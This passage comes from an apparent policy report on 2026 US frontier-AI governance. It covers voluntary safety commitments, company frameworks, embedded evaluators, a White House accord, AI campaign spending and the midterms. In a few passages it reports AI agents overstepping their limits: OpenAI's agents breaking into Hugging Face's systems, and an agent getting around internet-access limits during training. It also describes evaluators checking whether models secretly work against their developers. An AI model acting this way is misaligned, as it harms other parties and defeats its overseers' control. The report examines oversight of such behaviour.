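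A company scored a point only if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. Press reports and leaks did not count. The researchers searched for documents by hand and with an AI search tool, up to 31 December 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, took the top six places.

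Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. This is worrying for safety advocates because anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

But a company that scored zero may still have kept its promise. Companies have good reasons not to describe their defences in detail, and some of the signatories mostly use other companies' models. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all this. Their scores are best read as a measure of how much the public could verify, and the White House had created no way to check the rest.

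The study also cannot show whether companies kept the promises after Biden left office, because its evidence stops three weeks before then. It cannot separate what companies did because of the promises from what they would have done anyway.

Later scorecards were broader. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI developers on their general safety practices rather than on whether they had kept their promises. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

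### Seoul and the companies' own frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries made more specific promises. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit of February 2025, defining the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level.

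Most of the leading American developers published a safety framework, but some were late in publishing it or the reports meant to show how they applied it. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and then missed its own May 2025 deadline for finishing it. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. None of these companies withdrew from the Seoul commitments.

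The content of the frameworks also changed. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its framework letting it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them.

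Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its 2023 pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. That pledge was the main reason many advocates valued the company's original policy. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

A serious argument supports both revisions. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one may end up with the most capable model, and the public may be no safer. But the same argument applied in 2023, when Anthropic first made the pledge. A company's promise to pause only if it has a comfortable lead is unlikely to take effect in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

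### The pauses of August and September 2026

Six months later, companies did pause. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during a training run. OpenAI then announced a much wider pause for its most capable models, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

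These pauses are good evidence that a company will sometimes accept a real setback without a legal order, but weaker evidence that the frameworks work. The original idea was that tests would reveal a danger and the company would stop before anyone was harmed, but OpenAI's first pause came after its agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI also chose what each pause covered and when it would end.

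On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. MeriTalk reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. Two days later Trump called warnings that AI might destroy humanity a "HOAX". He wrote that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies and that restrictions would help China. The heads of three leading developers were now asking for more caution than the president wanted. Senator Bernie Sanders called their agreement "a start" but wanted a ban on developing AI smarter than any human.

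### New promises in September

Amodei also promised to let outside researchers work inside Anthropic with roughly the access an employee has. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day. These researchers, known in the field as embedded evaluators, can follow how a company trains a model and talk to the staff responsible. Earlier outside testers had mostly examined finished or nearly finished models.

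Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were meanwhile discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. Hassabis modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that polices American stockbrokers and is supervised by a federal agency. Brokers generally have to belong to it. An AI version without legal backing would be much weaker, since a developer could refuse to join.

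On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text sets out four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and ensures that models do not break into other systems.
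2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. But the government will not appoint a single auditor for them, and the text prescribes no single method of testing, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both comply even if their auditors examined quite different things.

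At the meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed on deadlines, none of which had passed as of early December. By the end of the month, each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards. Reuters quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance by the same date.

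### What the evaluators can see

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing this kind of arrangement, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses.

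Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company or depend on it. Accenture does not fit that description very well. METR, the non-profit that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, is a better choice. Anthropic announced the same day that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how far Anthropic was using AI to develop new models faster. The findings prompted calls for new regulation.

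OpenAI took longer and first had a dispute with its own staff. In October it dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders, and embedded evaluators depend on staff who are willing to talk to them.

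On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two published reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and test its monitoring | Narrower access than METR had proposed in October |
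| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

Researchers quickly objected that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to people who are not on the list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its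 relationships with the assessors.

The terms for publishing are more balanced. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a cut solely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

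Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo on grounds such as security or intellectual property. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the restriction does exist, and it lets the company withhold evidence before anyone can argue about publishing it.

These assessments are still a large improvement on what came before. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. One researcher described the agents' results as often wrong or overconfident. Four months gives people time to read the evidence themselves.

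Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but he also notes that the company cited the White House accord. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the sentence in which OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge of 12 September. The accord asks only for an outside evaluator and specifies no level of access, so OpenAI can plausibly meet it with a programme that falls well short of what Altman promised. Within about two months, a weaker promise had replaced a stronger one without any announcement.

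### Elections and competitors

By early December 2026 the order and the promises stood as follows.

| Measure | Does the text stand? | Is the content the same? | Have companies carried it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 order's reporting duty | No, revoked after less than 15 months | Ended | Officials surveyed companies once; the permanent rule never took effect |
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes | Yes | About half, judging by public evidence up to the end of 2024 |
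| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Most leading American developers published frameworks, some late |
| Companies' own frameworks | Yes, in new versions | No; OpenAI and Anthropic loosened theirs | Uneven |
| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Yes | Anthropic's largely; OpenAI's is narrower | Anthropic since October; OpenAI announced its first pilots in November |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | First deadlines at the end of December |

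The text of company promises has survived far better than that of executive action, but the promises do much worse when judged on content. One of the first promises Anthropic gave up was to stop when safeguards were inadequate, the promise that would have constrained developers most. The vaguer White House commitments are unchanged. Vague promises probably last longer because companies seldom need to get out of them.

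The order and the promises also failed for different reasons. Biden's order ended because voters chose a president who had promised to cancel it. OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their frameworks because each worried about what competitors would do. Advocates could see the threat to the order coming and knew the date of the election, but competitive pressure can weaken a company's promises at any time, and that risk grows as the race becomes closer and the models more dangerous.

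Elections and competition affect both company promises and executive action. When the first companies signed their promises in 2023, Biden's White House said it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities". After Trump took office in January 2025, the government had little interest in doing so until Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed it in the spring of 2026. David Sacks used the fear of losing to China to argue against Trump's own testing order.

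One advantage of company promises is that a president cannot revoke them. In 2026, Anthropic kept its limits on military uses of Claude even though the Pentagon shut it out of defence work. No federal agency could have resisted the president in that way. But the same independence also allowed Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause in the week it refused the Pentagon's terms.

A company that wants to be careful but fears its rivals has a good reason to support a law that binds its rivals too. This may be part of why OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act by September, as Rubio-Licht reported. Advocates also have a reason to take companies' promises seriously even when they doubt them, because a developer that already follows a practice loses little when a legislature requires it of everyone.

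### How a promise becomes a duty

Lawyers call promises and voluntary standards of this kind soft law. Iris Liu makes the case for it in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers*, a September 2026 essay from the Federation of American Scientists. Officials and companies can write soft law quickly and change it easily, and companies that help write the rules are less likely to fight them. But a company that ignores soft law risks only its reputation. Liu's main example is the voluntary review of models under the June 2026 order. She argues that soft law was never supposed to be permanent, and warns that the country could have "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

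The 2023 commitments support her, because the companies said they intended to follow them until regulations on the same issues came into force. In a looser version of the idea, the signatories of Trump's accord accepted that it might eventually make sense to write its measures into law. Neither text specifies who should do this or by when.

California took this step in 2025, when SB 53 turned the leading developers' voluntary frameworks into a legal duty.

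Suppose a company's framework says it will test every new model before release for its ability to help make biological weapons. In 2024 the company could have skipped the test for one model and faced nothing worse than criticism. If it skips the test now, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million, and an employee who reports the omission has some legal protection.

The company can still change the framework. For example, it could limit testing to models it considers likely to be dangerous, publish the new version with its reasons within 30 days, and then release the next model untested. SB 53 had been in force for almost two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and nothing in the law prevented the change.

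Enforcement may even encourage weaker promises. Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise and publicly verifiable. This is good advice for judging companies, but precise promises are also the easiest to sue over, so a company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may" before publication.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is trying another way to hold a company to its promises, a lawsuit. He sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack on 16 November, the day the company announced its assessors. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that he counts 80 known incidents. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he calls the company's promises about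 safety and security deceptive. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

Bonta's approach goes further than penalizing a company for breaking its published framework. It could cover anything a company tells the public about safety, and the sums could be far larger than $1 million. He still has to prove his allegations. If he wins, developers will have a strong reason to make their public statements match what they do, which they could do by improving their safeguards or by promising less.

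## Campaign money, cross-party alliances and the 2026 midterm elections

A coalition defeated the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, but advocates who wanted a federal statute still needed legislators to vote for one. Their opponents had also begun to fund campaigns. In August 2025, technology investors and the president of OpenAI backed the launch of Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The group wanted light federal rules that would override state laws. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the group's method to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 rewarding friendly candidates in both parties and punishing critics.

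A few months later two former congressmen, Brad Carson, a Democrat from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, founded Public First to oppose it. Carson also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation.

### Who paid

Leading the Future got nearly all its money from very few people. Its official filing, *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), records $50.3 million received by the end of 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million in the names of its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The next filing, *FEC Form 3X* (2026), adds $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026, nearly all of it again from Andreessen and Horowitz.

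The group announced a much larger figure, more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That figure included affiliated groups, and outsiders cannot check the total because one of them, the nonprofit Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

Public First's money is harder to trace because the filings name its parent nonprofit, Public First Action, but not the nonprofit's donors. The nonprofit had passed about $24 million to the network's three super PACs by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and its companion pages. Anthropic has disclosed a $20 million gift to the nonprofit, and Sledge reports that the company barred it from spending that money on elections. The condition may make little practical difference, because the nonprofit can spend Anthropic's money on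 its other work and other donors' money on campaigns. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million to the lead super PAC, and five Anthropic employees gave about $2.2 million in total.

Citation Needed's *Public First* notes that critics suspect Anthropic of promoting rules that would help its business. Whatever the company's motives, safety advocates now depend for much of their campaign funding on a developer they want the government to regulate.

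| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic arm | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Republican arm | American Mission | Defending Our Values |
| Spending for or against federal candidates, from official filings | $37.3 million | $26.4 million |
| Total spending, including other activity | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Largest race | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
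| Backed candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The first spending row leaves out state races and most of what the nonprofits do, which probably explains much of the gap between the two totals. The official filings also have limits. In May the Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, complained that Think Big and American Mission had hidden which firms made their advertisements by sending more than 90 per cent of their spending to two Delaware corporations, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026).

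### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law, ran for Congress in the 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Think Big spent $8.16 million against him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), and Jobs and Democracy spent $15.03 million supporting him. Sledge's slightly earlier count attributes $21.3 million of the two networks' $50.7 million in total primary spending to Bores's race.

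Bores, who wrote a frontier AI law, lost in June to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future helped defeat him, and other state legislators will have noticed. But Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, points out that Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The industry therefore did not gain an opponent of regulation. The balance of AI money can't explain the result either, because nearly twice as much was spent supporting Bores as opposing him.

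Leading the Future also lost some support over the victory. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said in October that he would not give again. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

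Both networks then mostly stayed out of close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

### What a win or a loss can show

Leading the Future's candidates won more often than Public First's, but Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats. A committee that backs 40 candidates, each with a 95 per cent chance of winning without help, should expect 38 victories even if its advertisements change nobody's mind. Some of Public First's races were harder. Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who co-chairs her party's House commission on AI, narrowly won her March primary with $1.6 million in support from Public First. The money may well have mattered in such a close race, though her advantages as an incumbent may have mattered more.

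Losses are also hard to interpret. Leading the Future's affiliates spent $5.2 million on Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The advertisements may have hurt Graham by tying her to an unpopular industry. But nearly half the money came from a committee that began advertising only in mid-October, when her backers probably already knew she was in trouble. Democrats were also gaining across the country. To isolate the money's effect, a researcher would have to compare similar candidates in similar races with and without such spending.

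Donors also cannot be sure what a winning candidate will do. Think Big spent over $1.1 million on Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who wants "federal guardrails" for AI. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, but he publicly supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

Still, the industry needs less from its allies in Congress than advocates need from theirs. Forty-one senators can block most bills, so Leading the Future can succeed if enough members quietly decline to act. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expected members to be "much more frightened of being on the wrong side of voters" than of the industry's spending, according to NDTV Profit. That may be true when the public is watching a final vote, but it is less likely when members are considering an amendment in committee.

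### Republicans who wanted more

In a May 2026 letter, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump allies requested mandatory testing and approval. This went much further than Biden's 2023 order, which only required companies to report their own test results. Trump kept testing voluntary in the order he signed in June, so they did not get their main demand. But the letter made it harder to dismiss mandatory testing as a Democratic idea.

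In September, Josh Hawley, the Missouri Republican who had opposed the moratorium, opened an inquiry into OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. He had already introduced a bill, with Democratic support, to require federal tracking of AI safety concerns. He said he wanted to protect workers, children and people living near data centres, and to make sure frontier models would not "blow up the internet and/or the world", according to The Korea Times' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*.

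Other Republicans showed interest in AI legislation the same week that Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk called for slower AI development. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said he had discussed a "path forward" on legislation with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. John Kennedy of Louisiana planned to offer a measure requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. House Speaker Mike Johnson was less interested and suggested that Trump call the companies to a meeting. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, thought several bills had enough votes to pass and blamed the leadership for not bringing them forward.

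Doug Fiefia won his Utah primary by 69.5 per cent to 30.5 after the White House had opposed his frontier AI bill. His win gives other Republican legislators some reason not to fear taking up AI legislation. Broadband Breakfast reports that he and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, lead a national task force of state legislators on AI.

Public First tried to build this kind of support with money. Apart from the Bores race, it spent more than twice as much through its Republican arm as through its Democratic one. Its structure combines the two plans that advocates had argued over in 2025. It has separate partisan groups, as Leicht wanted, under a parent that works with both parties, as Green-Lowe preferred. This gave it access to both parties, but the arms share donors and a parent, so a suspicious Republican could still see them as one movement.

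The Republicans that Defending Our Values backed often lost in November. The group spent about $1.6 million supporting Scott Singer and attacking one of his rivals in Florida, according to Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). Singer then lost to Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat whom Leading the Future had supported in his primary. Defending Our Values also backed Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on testing whether AI systems increase nuclear risks.

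In the House, Beyer, George Whitesides of California and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that month. Lau and colleagues report that its members plan to help write bills and act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it. They would use their contacts in industry, government and intelligence to find out what happened and brief Congress. The caucus cannot pass bills or issue subpoenas, but it gives members of both parties a place to work on frontier AI before they have to take a public position.

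### The vote of 3 November

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from Republicans, bringing their total to 30. The winning candidates for governor in Texas, Ohio and Georgia had opposed data centres in their platforms, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026).

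The Free Press Journal reported in *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* that voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures on restricting data centres, and that only one result favoured the industry. Some measures were outright bans, while others only advised officials or required another vote before construction. More than half were in Ohio, so they are not a national sample.

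Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reported that 23 per cent of voters in NBC's exit poll called "data centers" a "crucial" factor in their vote for Congress, and another 33 per cent called them a "major" one. The Free Press Journal gave the same total of 56 per cent but described the issue as "AI and data centers". On either wording, a voter angry about electricity bills and one afraid of losing control of AI could have given the same answer.

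In the same NBC poll, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. That shows strong distrust, but it does not show which rules people want or how much they would give up to get them. Nazzaro and Frazin also reported that the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy were bigger concerns.

### A mandate, or two parties with opposite answers?

Many Democrats took the result as a mandate to regulate. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Bores called an alliance with the worst of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law, won House seats with Public First's help. Congress will therefore have members who know how such laws work, whereas it had few in 2023.

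But a mandate to act on data centres is not necessarily a mandate to regulate frontier models. Democrats could satisfy many of these voters by protecting household electricity bills and letting towns refuse new data centres, without requiring any safety tests. Advocates faced the same difficulty in the 2025 coalition, whose members agreed on what to block but wanted quite different laws.

The other danger is that AI safety becomes a Democratic cause and Republicans reject it for that reason, as many did after Biden signed his order. Senator Ed Markey responded to the victory by promising "new forests for all of the subpoenas". Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan may advance her revised FRONTIER Act without Jay Obernolte, its Republican co-author. Texas Republicans may have learned that changing sides does not help, since Governor Greg Abbott stopped new permits for data centres and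 still lost. But his opponent said the pause was "in name only", so Republicans could also conclude that he changed too late or too little.

Republican and Democratic voters are less divided on data centres than their leaders are. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that most Republican voters opposed a new data centre in their area but still mostly voted for Republican candidates. This leaves room for a cross-party law, but it also shows that Republican politicians can ignore their voters on the subject and keep their support.

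The evidence so far suggests that the election made hearings and Democratic bills very likely but did much less to provide the Republican votes that a statute needs. Ending a Senate filibuster would take four of those votes. Possible supporters include Thune, Hawley, Kennedy and Todd Young, who sponsors the CAISI bill. Each has shown interest in some kind of AI legislation, but they have not agreed on a bill, and a Democratic campaign against Trump's friends in the technology industry would make agreement harder.

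A partisan split over AI policy would also do different damage than it did in 2023. Biden could act without Congress then, which let his successor undo the result the same way. Democrats cannot pass a partisan statute over a filibuster and a veto, so for the next two years a split would more likely mean that no statute passes at all.

In September, Trump called warnings about AI a hoax and, according to MeriTalk, wrote that the only "guardrails" AI needs are those of a "STRONG AND SMART" president. He described opposition to AI and data centres as a "SICK conspiracy" and told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". Two weeks later he signed a voluntary safety accord with six companies, so he may accept safeguards that he can present as his own.

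Even with every Democrat in favour, overriding a veto by President Trump would take the votes of 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 House Republicans. Few Republicans are likely to defy him over AI alone. In January 2021 Congress overrode his veto of the defence bill that contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, but members had reasons unrelated to AI for passing it.

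## Was executive action worth pursuing?

Advocates backed Biden's executive order in 2023 partly because they did not expect Congress to act, and by the end of 2026 Congress still had not passed a statute on frontier models. The order may have been a mistake if it achieved little in the fifteen months it was in force, or if it made a statute harder to pass.

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy argued in 2025 that the executive order would have reduced catastrophic risk only slightly, because a company could report that its model looked dangerous and then release it anyway. He thought advocates would have needed further laws to prevent that, and that going around Congress made those laws harder to get, so he could not see what the overall plan had been.

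One of his readers replied that the order had drawn attention to the companies' safety tests and made politicians more willing to discuss rules on how companies train models as well as how they release them. The reader thought that a company that must report bad results has a strong incentive to improve them, even if no further rule follows.

### What the order delivered

According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), agencies completed on schedule everything the order asked of them in its first year, more than 100 actions in all. Courtney Radsch put the number at 150 in Brookings' (2024) collection of scholars' anniversary assessments. The claim of full completion came from the administration itself, which published the list six days before the presidential election. The list also records what agencies produced, which is a poor guide to how much safer people became.

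The reporting duty shows that an action described as "completed" could still lack a permanent rule. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), published that January, counted disclosure requirements for developers among the finished 90-day tasks. By then the Commerce Department had only sent companies its one-time survey, and it never finalized the permanent rule.

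By October 2024, according to the White House, companies had reported the results of their red-team tests, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters to the Commerce Department. The White House did not reveal how many companies had reported or what officials had learned. The Defense Production Act protects such information as confidential, as the Bureau of Industry and Security noted in the Federal Register, so outsiders cannot judge whether the reports were useful.

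The White House also did not say whether any model had passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. The low end of the bureau's September 2024 estimate of how many companies exceeded its thresholds was zero, so officials may not have been certain of even one. Companies could owe a report before training such a model, because they also had to report plans and computing clusters. But they had reported test results too, which suggests either that at least one model had crossed the threshold by October or that companies were also reporting on smaller models.

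This record mostly supports Green-Lowe's view that the order did little to reduce risk directly. Confidentiality also weakens his reader's point about incentives, because a bad result puts much less pressure on a company when only officials with no power to act on it can read it. In July 2023, three months before the order, the leading companies had already promised to test their models, so it is hard to know how much testing the order added.

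Defenders of executive action have a better case on staff and methods. Agencies hired more than 250 AI specialists, and the Energy Department used its new tools to test models for nuclear risks. The AI Safety Institute began testing models before release and continued as CAISI after the repeal. When the White House became interested in testing again in 2026, CAISI already had experience doing it.

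Some agencies also did more than Biden had asked. His order required only a report on AI and cybersecurity from the Treasury, which also brought financial regulators together for a two-day symposium and asked the industry how it used AI. Aaron Klein of Brookings called this response "the gold standard". Another Brookings scholar, Nicol Turner Lee, warned that Congress needed to write the order's work into law to protect it from partisanship. She wrote this shortly before the 2024 election, when Congress had almost no time left to do it.

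### What the states copied

Several of the order's ideas reappeared in the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

| In the 2023 order | In the three state laws |
|---|---|
| A threshold of 10^26 operations | The same number |
| Weapons, automated hacking and evasion of human control as the main dangers | All three dangers, in the definition of catastrophic risk |
| Reports to the Commerce Department on red-team results | Published summaries of risk assessments |
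| Reports on how companies protect model weights | A section of the published safety framework |
| Advance notice of training plans | Nothing similar |
| Reports on large computing clusters | Nothing similar |
| A lower threshold for biological models | Nothing similar |

The compute threshold is the clearest sign of the order's influence. The number 10^26 has no special significance, so legislators almost certainly took it from the order, directly or through SB 1047. This supports the claim that the order helped make rules on training a normal subject for legislation.

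But the states left out the order's rules on hardware, and they based their laws' central requirement, that companies publish a safety framework and follow it, on what companies were already doing. California might well have passed something like SB 53 without Biden's order, though probably with a different threshold.

### How long executive orders last

In 2023, advocates could have consulted research on how long executive orders last. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (2017), the political scientist Sharece Thrower examined the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She used survival analysis, statistical methods for estimating how long something lasts and what shortens its life. She found support for her theory that an order's lifespan depends partly on fixed features of the order and partly on the changing political climate.

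Thrower's *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy* finds that orders presidents sign while in conflict with Congress last longer, because they tend to be of higher quality and to have more agreement behind them. That would have encouraged advocates, since Biden signed his AI order when Republicans held the House. But a president who disagrees with a predecessor has more reason to revoke the predecessor's orders, and Trump disagreed with Biden about nearly everything.

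The encouraging result, on divided government, turned out to be the less reliable one. In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky rechecked Thrower's data and found errors, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president. After they corrected the errors, the estimated effect of divided government could be positive, negative or negligible, depending on which other factors they controlled for. Disagreement between presidents was the most robust predictor.

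Lowande and Poznansky studied about 6,500 orders from 1937 to January 2021 and found that presidents had left about three quarters of them in place. They also separated orders whose results are hard to undo, such as those that sell land or release secret documents, from orders that only change rules or start a process. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of the first type and 30 per cent of the second. In 2015, for example, Obama recalled some military equipment from local police forces. Trump revoked that order in 2017, but the National Guard in Michigan had already destroyed the state's recalled armoured vehicles in target practice.

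Biden's AI order was mostly easy to reverse, since it told officials to write rules, guides and reports. The coefficients in Lowande and Poznansky's supplement imply a rough historical revocation rate for such orders. When a president signed one under divided government and the other party then won the White House, the new president revoked it within the next term in about 15 to 20 per cent of cases. For orders with results that are hard to undo, the rate was 5 to 10 per cent.

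In October 2023, advocates had fairly good historical grounds to expect the executive order to survive even a Republican victory. This supports the decision to pursue it, at least given what they knew then.

The historical rate was nonetheless a poor guide to Trump's return. According to the paper *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 of Clinton's orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine of Bush's, and Trump revoked eleven of Obama's on taking office in 2017. In 2025 Trump revoked 67 executive orders on his first day. Less than five weeks after Biden signed this order, Trump had also promised to cancel it. After that, advocates had no good reason to treat it as an average order, and finishing the reporting rule should have become much more urgent.

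*Between Two Fires* also suggests a reason Trump did not keep the parts of the order he might have liked. Rewriting an order takes a lot of work and coordination between agencies, while revoking it takes a single decision. Between 1949 and 2013, fewer than 1 per cent of amendments essentially rewrote the order they changed. A long order that combined tests for biological weapons with policies on discrimination was therefore likely to be kept or revoked as a whole. A separate order on frontier models would at least have made the new administration consider that subject separately.

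The research on revocation is also limited because an order can stay in force and still achieve little. An order from Trump's first term required agencies to publish lists of their uses of AI. Writing for Brookings, Sorelle Friedler pointed out that the Justice Department listed four uses in 2023 and left out facial recognition, although government auditors had found that it used the technology extensively.

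The most useful finding for advocates is probably that some effects of executive action are hard to undo. Trump could end the reporting duty, but officials still knew what companies had already told them. If Biden had found a lawful way to make companies publish their test results, those results would have remained public after the repeal.

### A break-even calculation

Green-Lowe's argument depends on comparing a short-lived order with a longer-lasting statute. The following numbers are purely illustrative, but they help show where he and his critics disagree.

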